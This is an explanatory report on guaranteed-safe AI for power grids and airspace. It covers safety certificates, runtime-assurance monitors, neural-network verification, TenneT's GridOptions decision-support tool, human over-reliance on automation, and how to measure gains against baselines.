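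Certificates for physical systems can work in a similar way. Suppose a line starts the evening at 60°C and must never exceed 75°C. It is enough to show that, whenever the line is at 75°C, the currents the controller allows can't warm it any further, so nobody needs to calculate every possible temperature curve. Mathematicians call this a barrier certificate. Dalrymple's list of useful types also includes branch-and-bound certificates, which are related to the German railway assistant's proof that its plan is within 10% of the best possible.

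If a neural network controls a whole grid, people may be unable to write a suitable barrier by hand. Ammann's revised thesis therefore proposes training a second neural network as the certificate. The checker would only have to confirm that this second network has the required mathematical properties, which is far easier than finding the network.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of human-written code. People would then have to understand the checker, but not the AI or the proof. They would still have to get the model and the specification right, because no checker can detect that someone entered the wrong rating for a power line. In the ARIA workflow, groups of affected people also deliberate over the acceptable risk and make the final decision on whether to deploy.

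### The guarantee in symbols

The certificate has to establish a statement of this form:

∀ C ∈ I: P(unsafe trajectory | C) ≤ p

In words, for every condition C in a stated family I, the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most p. On a grid, C might be one evening's weather and demand, and which plants are working. A trajectory is everything that happens from that starting point while the controller runs, and the specification defines which trajectories are unsafe. The family I can be infinite. For example, it might cover every air temperature from −10°C to 35°C and every level of demand up to a record peak.

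Dalrymple contrasts this with two ways companies test AI models. In an evaluation, testers put a fixed set of questions to a model and estimate how often it gives an unsafe answer. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst answers they can. Both methods can reveal a problem, but neither gives much assurance about untested inputs.

Suppose a team replays 1,000 evenings of grid operation, and its tool overloads a line on both of the evenings when the temperature reached 35°C. The tool's average failure rate is 0.2%, so it passes a test that allows 1%. But it could not get a certificate with p at 1%, because the guarantee has to hold for the worst condition in the family, and on a 35°C evening the tool's probability of failure may be close to 100%. If the sample had contained no hot evenings, the tool would have had a perfect record, and even a much larger sample can miss rarer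 failures.

The guarantee does not cover anything outside the family I. If the family stops at 35°C, the certificate gives no assurance at 36°C. A developer could make almost any tool certifiable by choosing a narrow enough family, so p means little unless the developer publishes I with it.

Guarantees also differ in strength. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes three kinds. A proof can show that something never happens, for example that two subsystems never operate at the same time. It can put a firm limit on a probability, such as a 1% chance that a component overheats. Or it can show only that an estimate would become correct if the computer ran for long enough. The last kind is weaker because at any given moment the estimate may still be missing a way for the system to fail. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee needs at least a known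 limit on how much the verifier has left uncovered. By that standard, passing a million automated tests would not be enough to make a grid tool safeguarded.

### Two parallel lines

A smaller version of the earlier two-line example shows how the gatekeeper would work. Two parallel lines run from a windy region to a city, each able to carry 100 MW, and a dispatch tool proposes to send 160 MW in total. The plan is within limits while both lines are working, but it breaks the specification's N-1 rule, so it has no valid certificate and the gatekeeper rejects it. The largest transfer that passes is 100 MW. The rule allows no exceptions for single faults, so p is zero.

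At the prices used earlier, moving 60 MW from a wind farm to a gas plant costs £9,600 an hour. British engineers already apply the N-1 rule, so a safeguarded tool that met the rule at this cost would be no improvement on existing operations. It would have to meet the same rule at a lower cost.

So far, the family I has included only a rating of 100 MW. Lines lose heat more slowly in hot, still air, so they can carry less power. If I also includes hot-weather ratings down to 85 MW, the guarantee has to hold at 85 MW, and the cap on the transfer falls to that level. The wider guarantee costs another £2,400 an hour, even on cold evenings when the lines could safely carry more. The team could recover some of this money by linking the cap to the measured temperature, but the world model would then have to include the thermometers and their errors.

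Now suppose a corroded joint has reduced the true rating of one line to 80 MW, and nobody knows. The tool sends 85 MW with a valid certificate, and for months each line carries 42.5 MW without trouble. Then the healthy line fails, and the damaged one has to carry all 85 MW, 5 MW above its true rating. The proof contains no error, but it assumes a line rated at 85 MW or more, which is no longer true of the damaged line.

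Sensors might reveal the damage in advance, but the signs would be hard to detect. A line's heating rises roughly with the square of the current. If a line warms by 40°C at its full rating, then at 42.5 MW a line rated at 85 MW warms by 10°C and one rated at 80 MW by 11.3°C. The operator would have to notice a difference of 1.3°C in a line whose temperature also varies with the wind.

### Approving each action as the system runs

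It is often too hard to prove in advance that a large neural network will always behave well, but each action can be checked just before it takes effect. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual design, the Simplex architecture. Like Ammann's automated system, it has a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The main controller may be too complex to verify, but the backup can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

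The monitor has to check whether the backup could still recover after the proposed action, not just whether the next moment is safe. An aircraft one second from a mountain hasn't hit anything yet, but it is too late to turn. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, used this kind of check to prove that a system can stay safe even if nobody has verified the main controller or the backup.

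Their proof is by induction, showing that the system starts safe and that each safe step leads to another. At the start, the monitor holds a recovery plan that would keep the system within its limits indefinitely. At each step, the main controller proposes an action and the backup proposes a recovery plan that begins with that action. The monitor then checks whether the new plan would keep the system safe under every disturbance in the model.

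If the proposed action would lead to a safe state with a safe recovery plan, the system carries it out and stores the rest of the new plan in place of the old one. If it would not, or if the calculation takes too long, the system carries out the first action of the stored plan and keeps the rest. In both cases the system moves to a safe state with a safe recovery plan still in storage. The same argument applies to every later step, so the system never leaves its limits, however badly the main controller behaves.

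On the two lines, this method could allow more than 100 MW by using the short-term capacity described earlier, which here is 120 MW for twenty minutes. The monitor could approve a transfer of 120 MW if a battery in the city can replace 20 MW of wind power within a minute. As the battery ran low, one more step at 120 MW would eventually leave too little charge to cover a fault. The monitor would reject that step and bring the transfer down to 100 MW while the battery could still cover one.

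A safe resting state is harder to find for a grid than for many machines. A self-driving car can pull over and stop, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. A grid has to keep running, so its recovery plan must end in a secure pattern of generation engineers can maintain for hours. That pattern is most likely the dispatch the existing control room staff would have chosen. The demonstration would then need to keep the old method staffed and ready, which would reduce any saving.

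A monitor could also satisfy the safety proof by rejecting every new action, which would leave the system running permanently on its backup. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives the conditions under which the main controller keeps full control. The controller's actions must always leave a way to recover, the backup must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan. Real components will not fully meet these conditions, so a demonstration should report how often the monitor overruled the AI. If it did so at 40% of steps, much of the measured performance would come from the backup.

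### What researchers have verified

The best-known early case comes from aviation. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford tested a new proof program, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The designers of ACAS Xu had compressed a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes into 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Reluplex proved, for example, that most of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of positions. It also found inputs for which a network violated a property it was supposed to have.

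These proofs covered only the relation between a network's inputs and its advice. They did not show that two aircraft following the advice would stay apart, because that also depends on how aircraft move and how soon they respond. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want proofs about outcomes, which require a world model.

Mehmood and colleagues added a monitor to a simulation of F-16 fighters. Imperfect neural networks steered up to 15 aircraft across a circle, and when the networks had direct control, two aircraft collided. With the monitor, all 15 crossed in a pattern that resembled a roundabout, staying at least 1,500 feet apart. That distance is about a twentieth of the 5 nautical miles that en-route controllers maintain, and the monitor was given the same equations that modeled the aircraft.

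In power systems, the most relevant neural networks approximate optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest way to run generators within the limits of the grid. The exact calculation is slow, but a trained network can give an answer almost at once. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, report the first verification of all the operating limits for large networks of this kind. The limits cover voltages, generator output and the current in each line. The test grids had 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. One design predicts two voltage values for every bus, so on the largest grid it produces nearly 1,600 numbers, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network.

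Their method passes ranges through the network instead of single values. If two signals each lie between 0 and 1, a neuron that subtracts one from the other must produce something between −1 and 1. This range always contains the true answer but can be wider than necessary. If the two signals are always equal, for example, the true answer is always 0. Over many layers the ranges can become too wide to prove anything. Giraud and colleagues therefore calculate the ranges during training and penalise the network for its worst possible violation, as well as for errors on individual examples.

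"Verified" here means only that, for each limit, the method proves a maximum amount by which the network could violate it. If that maximum is zero, the network cannot violate the limit. If it is, say, a 3% line overload, an engineer can use that figure to choose a safety margin, but the line could still overload by up to 3%.

Giraud and colleagues also accept a mismatch of up to 1% between total generation and demand, following earlier work. On an evening with 30,000 MW of demand, reserves would have to cover up to 300 MW. Errors in different places can also cancel out. If the network's estimate is 20 MW too high in one town and 20 MW too low in another, the total is right, but the line between the towns may carry 20 MW more than predicted. Giraud and colleagues report the error at individual buses so that such cases remain visible.

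The design closer to real operation is harder to verify. A control room sends instructions to generators, and a network that predicts those instructions needs a separate program to calculate the resulting voltages and flows. That program repeats its calculation until the answer settles, and the ranges can't be carried through it. A network that predicts all the voltages directly avoids this problem, but it is larger and its ranges are looser. The optimisation problem also has no N-1 condition, so a network could pass every check and still propose 160 MW for the two lines.

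Worst cases matter because they can be far from the average. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) cites networks whose plans cost on average less than 1% more than the best plan, but whose worst-case excess was orders of magnitude larger. It argues that using formal verification to decide which networks to adopt takes a lot of computation and is too pessimistic, because one unusual case would disqualify a network that is excellent on nearly every evening. The alternative is to certify each answer separately, as the German railway assistant does with its plans. An operator could then use the network's plan on most evenings and run the slow calculation on the rest. This seems more practical for a first demonstration, as long as the slow calculation finishes in time.

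Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks on systems that included a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs about code hold in service, but the software was not a learned controller, and the result doesn't show whether proofs about weather, generators and demand would also hold.

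### Markets, people and undocumented equipment

Critics of guaranteed safe AI accept the mathematics but doubt the world model. Ammann quotes Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which argues that any guarantee will apply only to a "severely simplified" picture of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had guarantees that the onboard software would run as designed, but none that the landing would succeed.

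Control rooms offer many examples that support this objection. Traders change their plans for commercial reasons, and pilots take different times to respond to a clearance. Some equipment is missing from the operator's records, and Dalrymple's own list of energy problems includes keeping network models up to date as people install rooftop solar panels. Thousands of unrecorded panels might disconnect at the same voltage during a fault, which could turn a manageable loss of power into a serious one. Similarly, an airspace simulator, such as the one in Britain's Project Bluebird, may not closely match real flights.

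Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that is safe within the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error at each five-minute step, this minimum is 99.97% for a day but only about 90% for a year. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. The formula is correct, but there is no obvious way to estimate ε for equipment that nobody has recorded.

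One proposal for modelling people is to list what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and to require safety in every case. Ammann calls the general approach sound overapproximation. For example, a model can be correct in saying that a temperature will stay below 50°C without predicting the exact figure, and a correct upper limit is often enough for a safety proof.

In the example of the two lines, suppose a generator's owner may add up to 30 MW after the tool has fixed its plan, for reasons that nobody can model. With the 85 MW cap, the tool can plan to send only 55 MW. The guarantee then holds whatever the owner adds within that limit, but it costs an extra £4,800 an hour. If the owner could add 85 MW, the tool could not plan to send any power, and the guarantee would be useless. The dispute is about whether the assumed set of behaviours can cover everything that might really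 happen and still leave the tool room to do useful work.

In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic who says he was offered co-authorship of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. He also complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but about advanced AI in general when discussing importance. Another commenter asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

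Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, replies there that engineers in every field deal with a complicated world by designing systems simple enough to reason about. Chip makers follow design rules that give strong guarantees of how a chip will behave. His point partly applies to control rooms, where rules already limit what people can do. British generators must declare their planned output an hour ahead, and a pilot who has read back a clearance to descend to 34,000 feet will rarely climb instead. Nobody has comparable rules for how a person might respond to a persuasive chatbot. The objection about people is therefore much weaker for grids and airspace than for general-purpose AI, but the objection about undocumented equipment remains strong.

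Dalrymple and colleagues argue more broadly that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models of the world are possible. This has little bearing on a dispatch tool, which could do harm through an ordinary mistake. It also doesn't follow that people could read or audit such a model. They also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a certified tool to an uncertified one with the same test results. An auditor could find the 85 MW figure in the model and send someone to inspect the line.

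Monitoring covers some of what the model leaves out. Software can compare incoming measurements with the model's predictions and hand over to the backup when they disagree. This is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on real conditions staying within I, and the monitor can test whether they do. The same critic likes the idea but goes too far in calling it "entirely pointless" for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. However, the monitor can only test what shows up in measurements. It could easily detect a temperature of 36°C, but the corroded joint might stay hidden until the other line failed.

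The critic adds that he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. A certified tool on a real grid would have been a fair test of that bet. ARIA's verified software will be a much easier test, because programmers can read every line of a program, whereas nobody has a complete list of what is connected to a grid.

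## Advice, approval and automatic action

A certificate can limit what a tool proposes or does, but someone still has to decide how much of the work to leave to the operator. On the windy evening when losing one of two lines would overload the other, software could help the engineer in five ways. It could show her information, such as a forecast that the problem will begin at 6 p.m. It could offer several options, such as cutting a wind farm's output, discharging a battery or switching a substation, and leave the choice to her. It could recommend one of these. It could announce that it will cut the wind farm's output in two minutes unless she vetoes it. Or it could make the cut by itself and record what it did.

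Showing information, offering options and recommending an action are all decision support, because nothing happens until a person acts. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a typical grid assistant that recommends one action to the dispatcher, with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept the action, ask for an explanation, or look for a better one using her own power-flow calculations.

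A tool that acts unless an engineer vetoes it is already autonomous. If she is on the telephone about another fault, the action goes ahead without her, whereas a recommendation would not take effect until she approved it. Which default is safer depends on the case. Waiting is dangerous when one line has failed and the other will overheat in twenty minutes, but it usually does little harm when the tool proposes to act on a doubtful forecast for tomorrow.

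### The European aviation levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much authority they leave to the end user, such as a pilot or a controller. The table shows the levels from EASA's March 2024 concept paper, with an invented grid example for each.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Grid example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers and analyses information | Full | Forecasts an overload at 6 p.m. |
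| 1B | Supports the choice of an action | Full | Lists three remedies, or suggests one |
| 2A | Decides and acts as the user directs | Full | Sends the instructions for a plan the engineer chose |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Adjusts wind farms all evening while the engineer watches |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person on call | Limited, after an alert | Runs a region until an alarm brings in an engineer |
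| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Runs a region with nobody on duty |

At level 2, the user can still override every decision and action, so a system that acts unless vetoed belongs there. At level 3A, the user can override the system only when safety requires it. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a level 0, for software that analyses information without direct contact with a user or any link to decisions. Guidance on level 3 is still a draft, which EASA (2026) released in June as part of a proposed new issue of the concept paper, taking comments until 12 August.

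Level 1B covers both a list of options and a single suggestion. EASA's example of a simple case is a radio frequency that the user confirms or amends. The levels describe who has authority, but they are a poor guide to how likely the user is to notice a mistake. A user can accept a single plan without examining it, but has to look at how three plans differ to choose between them.

### Testing the operator with the tool

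In decision support, a tool's mistake does no harm until an operator accepts it. Testing the tool alone can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the service.

Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time, and operators accept 98% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. In 1,000 decisions, operators accept 931 of the 950 right recommendations and reject 19. They accept 30 of the 50 wrong ones and reject 20. Accepted errors are therefore 3% of all decisions.

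The final number of errors also depends on how often the operators are right in the 39 cases where they reject the advice. If they are right 97% of the time when they decide for themselves, they make about one more error, for a total of 31. That is fewer than the 50 errors from the tool alone but more than the 30 the operators would have made without it, so introducing the tool has made the service slightly worse. If the operators alone are right only 90% of the time, the same tool cuts their errors from 100 to about 34.

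A more accurate tool might not help if operators stop checking it. Suppose a new version is right 97% of the time, and operators see so few mistakes that they accept every recommendation without checking. They would still accept 30 errors in every 1,000 decisions.

A demonstration should above all report the error rate of operators with the tool, next to that of comparable operators without it. The tool's accuracy and the two acceptance rates should come next, because they help explain the result. The overall acceptance rate, 96.1% in the example, is the easiest number to collect and the least useful, since it would go up if operators caught fewer mistakes. The report should also describe how serious the accepted errors were, because a plan that costs £500 too much and one that blacks out a town each count as one error.

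The 60% is the hardest of these numbers to measure. Even 1,000 decisions would include only 50 pieces of wrong advice, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. In a simulator, testers can plant wrong advice to get more cases. But if they plant too much, the operators will become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work.

### GridOptions in the Dutch control room

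TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has put a decision support tool called GridOptions into its control room. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024), a paper from TenneT, the software company Artelys and Delft University of Technology, describes the first version. That version covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid where cheap land has attracted many solar parks and the lines have little spare capacity. Every evening, operators check whether this area will stay within its limits the next day. Their earlier software could show where congestion would arise but did not suggest what to do about it.

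GridOptions looks for remedies that use only switches in substations. A substation is a junction where power lines meet on thick metal conductors called busbars. If it has two busbars, operators can open the switch between them, called a coupler, and divide the lines between the two busbars. Power then takes different paths through the surrounding grid, which may relieve an overloaded line. This costs far less than paying a wind farm to stop and a gas plant to start.

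The best switching plan is hard to find by hand because there are so many combinations. The area has nine substations that operators can reconfigure. If each had five settings, one with the coupler closed and four with it open, there would be almost two million combinations for each hour. GridOptions allows at most three open couplers at a time, which in this example would leave about 6,000.

The program first quickly estimates the power flows for every permitted combination, both with all equipment working and after each possible single fault. It discards combinations in which one fault would cut off part of the grid. It then selects from the rest those that stay within limits for long stretches of the day, so that operators don't have to keep switching.

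The program then assembles these combinations into strategies, each of which gives the state of every substation throughout the day. It represents the day as a map on which each point is one combination at one time. Each move between points has a penalty, which increases with the load on the lines, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching. A standard shortest-path method finds the route from morning to night with the lowest total penalty.

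The best plan depends on how much weight is given to reducing line load and to limiting the number of switching steps. In a hypothetical case, doing nothing would leave a line at 112% of its limit after a fault. Two switching steps would bring that down to 98%, and eight would bring it down to 91%. If each step counts as much as one percentage point of load, the eight-step plan is better because its total is lower, at 99 against 100. If each step counts as two points, the two-step plan is better, at 102 against 107.

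GridOptions tries many random sets of weights instead of settling on one. It then groups the resulting strategies by the substations they use and keeps the best few from each group, which usually leaves 20 to 30 for the day. Researchers call this a quality-diversity search because it looks for solutions that are both good and different from one another. TenneT's usual simulation software recalculates the flows for these strategies in full, and the operator compares them in a table showing the highest load and the number of substations to switch at each time of day. She can also open a drawing of the exact switches.

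Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%. They also report a significant improvement over the strategies that operators often consider, which is the more relevant comparison with existing operations, but they give no figures for it. They leave an analysis of many congested days for later. The 10–20% reduction was calculated for a forecast day and has yet to be checked against what really happened on the grid. Viebahn and colleagues recommend such checks and note that day-ahead forecasts are usually flawed.

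The first deployment was simpler than the full method. The search took too long to run every evening, and unfamiliar strategies each day could have overwhelmed the operators, who have to understand a strategy thoroughly before they use it. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist of strategies. Each evening the software calculated how these would perform the next day, while the full search ran separately on historical days. Staff could then update the shortlist about once a month, after going through the new strategies with the operators. No step of this version uses machine learning, although TenneT calls the tool AI. The paper mentions machine learning only as a possible way to make the tool faster.

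### What the operators thought of it

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of how people used GridOptions. All eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators, took part one at a time in the control room. Each filled in a questionnaire about trust in AI and worked through 11 small tasks with the tool. Three later did broader tasks while the researchers recorded their steps, and then rated the tool's usability and their own workload. The researchers chose two of the three for doing very well in the first session and the third for doing less well.

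| Measure (0 to 100) | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the small tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI support | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the expected steps | 100 | 3 |
| Similarity between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

No operator failed a task, and four completed all of them without help. Two had a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. In the questionnaire, the operators reported little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but expected them to be useful.

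These results are good evidence that operators can use the software, but they don't show that it improves grid operation, because success meant finding the right screens and buttons, and nobody did the same work without the tool. The workload score of zero came from three people doing a few tasks with no emergency, and it would probably rise during a busy evening. The researchers, some of whom work for TenneT, say that stress might change the results. They also say the test included no cases where the AI's solution was poor, so it is unknown how often operators would accept wrong advice.

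In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped checking the substation drawing, the last step before choosing a strategy, because they already knew which switches the strategy involved. This is reasonable with a fixed shortlist and saves time, but it could also lead an operator to miss a change in a familiar plan.

TenneT's designers expect that giving operators several plans to choose from will reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because operators see the evidence for and against each plan. That seems plausible when one plan is worse than the others. But if the forecast for tomorrow's sunshine is wrong, all the plans depend on the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it.

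Operators may also have no time to compare plans. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to TenneT operators explain their reasoning aloud. A day ahead, operators had plenty of time but uncertain forecasts, whereas in real time they knew what was wrong and had to act quickly. Koster and colleagues therefore propose that the operator explore groups of plans for several possible forecasts the day before. After an unexpected fault, she would instead tell the software which region to search and give it less than five minutes to find a remedy. GridOptions does not yet support this exchange, because information flows only from the tool to the operator.

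### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means trusting a tool more than its accuracy justifies. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, and an error of omission when she misses a problem that the tool did not flag. The acceptance example counts only errors of commission. If GridOptions missed an overload, there would be no advice to accept or reject, so a demonstration should also count problems that both the tool and the operator missed.

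Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring good advice. It often follows false alarms, but it sometimes happens because the advice is too much trouble to use, as the German railway dispatchers found when several conflicts arose at once.

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers a conflict-detection aid in a simulator. The controllers performed better and had less mental workload when the aid was reliable, but when it was inaccurate they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were with no aid.

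In *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (2014), Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested whether air traffic controllers would accept a computer's advice by showing them human solutions disguised as the computer's. Some were the controller's own earlier solutions to the same conflict, and others came from colleagues who had solved it differently. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often but still rejected some. They may have distrusted the machine or may not always solve a conflict the same way, so a rejection is weak evidence that the advice was bad.

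More recent experiments mostly involve other professions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw advice and could then change their minds. One group switched to match incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. These figures are far below the 60% in the invented example, but they measure something different, because the participants had already committed to an answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists deciding before seeing the advice among the methods that reduce over-reliance, so an operator who sees the recommendation first may be easier to mislead.

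Experts doing their own jobs may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four studies without such evidence, experts worked on tasks that matched their jobs. Many of the studies that found bias used paid online participants, who had little reason to check the advice. The much weaker evidence of bias among experts doing realistic tasks is encouraging for control rooms, but a few studies cannot rule out a serious problem in a particular one.

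It isn't clear whether time pressure makes over-reliance on automation worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which is about pathologists, cites one study in which people under time pressure depended more on automation and another in which they depended on it less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A grid demonstration would therefore have to measure reliance in its own control room, including when operators are under pressure.

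Designers can reduce over-reliance by asking operators to choose before they see the recommendation. This works when planning the next day, but it would waste minutes after a fault. Designers can also add explanations, although these sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. They should therefore help with switching plans, because finding a plan takes a long search, but checking it against the forecast takes a single power-flow calculation.

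### Loss of skill

An operator who follows good advice for years may become worse at the job without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Control-room work is almost entirely mental, so the skills it requires may fade more easily than manual flying skills.

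A more recent study in medicine gives an estimate of how large the loss of skill could be. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to detect growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

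Skill loss could undermine the safeguard, because a grid's backup plan would probably depend on experienced staff. If they have not planned an evening without the tool for three years, the backup may be worse than it was when engineers approved the system. Skill loss could also distort the comparison with existing operations. If researchers measured how staff perform unaided only after a year with the tool, the tool would appear more useful than it was. Researchers should measure unaided performance before the tool arrives and again later, and the grid operator could schedule regular shifts without it.

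### When approval becomes a formality

The best reason to leave the decision to a human operator is that the operator may know something the model doesn't. For example, a maintenance crew might have phoned an hour ago about a damaged joint. TenneT leaves the final choice to its operators partly so that they can use information that wasn't available when the software ran. Such information is especially useful with a certified tool, because the tool's remaining dangerous mistakes come from errors in the world model or the specification. An operator with other sources of information might catch those errors, unless the certificate makes her less likely to check.

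The main objection to requiring approval is that the operator may approve everything. Suppose the operators in the earlier example accepted 98% of the wrong advice as well as 98% of the right advice. They would approve 49 of the 50 mistakes, and the total number of errors would be almost the same as if the tool had acted alone. The value of approval depends on operators accepting wrong advice less often than right advice. If they accept 98% of the right advice but only 60% of the wrong advice, their check removes more than a third of the tool's errors.

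Workload can close that gap even when operators are conscientious. If a tool makes 60 recommendations an hour and each takes two minutes to check, one engineer can check only half of them and has to approve the rest unchecked or leave them unused. EASA warns in its 2026 paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. Workload also raises a question of fairness. EASA considers accountability unchanged at levels 1 and 2, so a controller could have to answer for a clearance that she had five seconds to assess.

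The argument for human approval is therefore strongest for the next day's plan, when the operator has time to check it and may know something the forecast is missing, and weakest just after a fault. One compromise is for the operator to approve a recovery plan in advance, for example in the afternoon, and for the software to carry it out if the line fails that evening. Operators can also make some actions automatic once they have enough experience with the advice. Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, has moved from advice to automatic activation.

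A demonstration could test whether operator approval is worthwhile for a particular task by running the same scenarios with the operators alone, the tool alone and the two together. If the operators with the tool do no better than the tool alone, the approval step adds delay and makes them responsible for mistakes they have no practical way of catching.

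## What counts as an improvement over existing operations

When a trial scores operations with and without a tool, the meaning of the difference depends on the baseline the trial uses. A developer who picks the baseline after seeing the results can make almost any tool look good.

### Four baselines

The easiest baseline to beat is doing nothing. On the windy evening, that means leaving 700 MW on each of the two lines and hoping that neither fails. A tool that does better than this has some useful effect, but it may still be worse than an engineer, because any engineer on shift would also have acted.

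The historical record covers what the control room did and what that cost. It is the only baseline that measures the existing operation itself, including its interruptions and mistakes. Its weakness is that other things change between the period it covers and the trial. Reitzes (2009) estimated that power production costs in the US Midwest fell by almost 4%, or about $261 million a year, as the region moved in two stages to an organised market with central dispatch. That gain came from a change in market organisation, and Reitzes notes that power plants would become more efficient over time anyway. If an AI tool had been introduced in the same years, costs would have fallen compared with the old record even if the tool had no effect.

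Comparing the AI tool with a well-tuned conventional optimiser that has the same information shows what the AI adds. It would be better for the grid operator's own engineers or an independent team to build the optimiser, because a company selling an AI tool has little reason to tune a rival well.

The hindsight optimum is the cheapest way the service could have been run if everyone had known in advance what would happen. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington DC, calculates it with a program called Perfect Dispatch. The paper *Perfect Dispatch* (Gisin, Gu and colleagues, 2010) describes the program as a baseline for real-time operation that simulates the market again after the event. The simulation has no forecast errors or unexpected generator failures (Nazemi and Giacomoni, 2023).

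No control room can be expected to match that score, but comparing against it corrects for how difficult a period was. Suppose a mild year costs 100 and could have cost 90, while a hot year costs 120 and could have cost 112. The total cost rose by a fifth, but the avoidable part fell from 10 to 8, so the control room did better in the hot year.

PJM (2012) reported that working towards perfect dispatch had saved $199 million in 2011 and $455 million since 2008. The announcement doesn't mention AI. PJM set itself a demanding goal each year and improved its scheduling, particularly of expensive gas and oil turbines. A control room can evidently save a lot of money by measuring its avoidable costs and trying to reduce them.

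### How much of the gain needs AI

In this invented example, a control room's recorded costs for one winter are 100. Operators using an AI tool work through the same evenings at a cost of 94. A conventional optimiser given the same new data as the AI tool achieves 95, and the lowest possible cost, calculated with hindsight, is 90.

The tool cut costs by 6% and closed 60% of the gap between recorded operations and the best possible result. Both figures are accurate, but the optimiser would have saved 5 of those 6 percentage points without AI, so AI accounts for only 1.

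Another run could divide the 5 points between the new data and the optimiser. If the old procedure with the new data costs 97, the data account for 3 points and the optimiser for 2. But if the optimiser with the old data costs 99, the optimiser seems to be worth only 1 point and the data 4. Each saves more when the other is also in use, so there is no single correct division. A trial's report should therefore include the result for every combination tested.

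For a grid operator with a bill of £1 billion a year, the AI tool would save £60 million and the optimiser £50 million. The AI tool is the better purchase only if its extra cost, including the cost of proving it safe, is less than £10 million a year. This £10 million difference in savings is also the fairest measure of what the AI itself achieved.

That smaller gain is much harder to detect. Suppose the difference between two methods typically varies by 10 points from one evening to the next, and a team wants a standard error no larger than a third of the gain. The team needs 25 evenings to detect a gain of 6 points but 900 evenings, or about two and a half years, to detect a gain of 1. A short trial could therefore show that the tool beats the record without showing whether the AI contributed anything.

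### From a better score to an improvement

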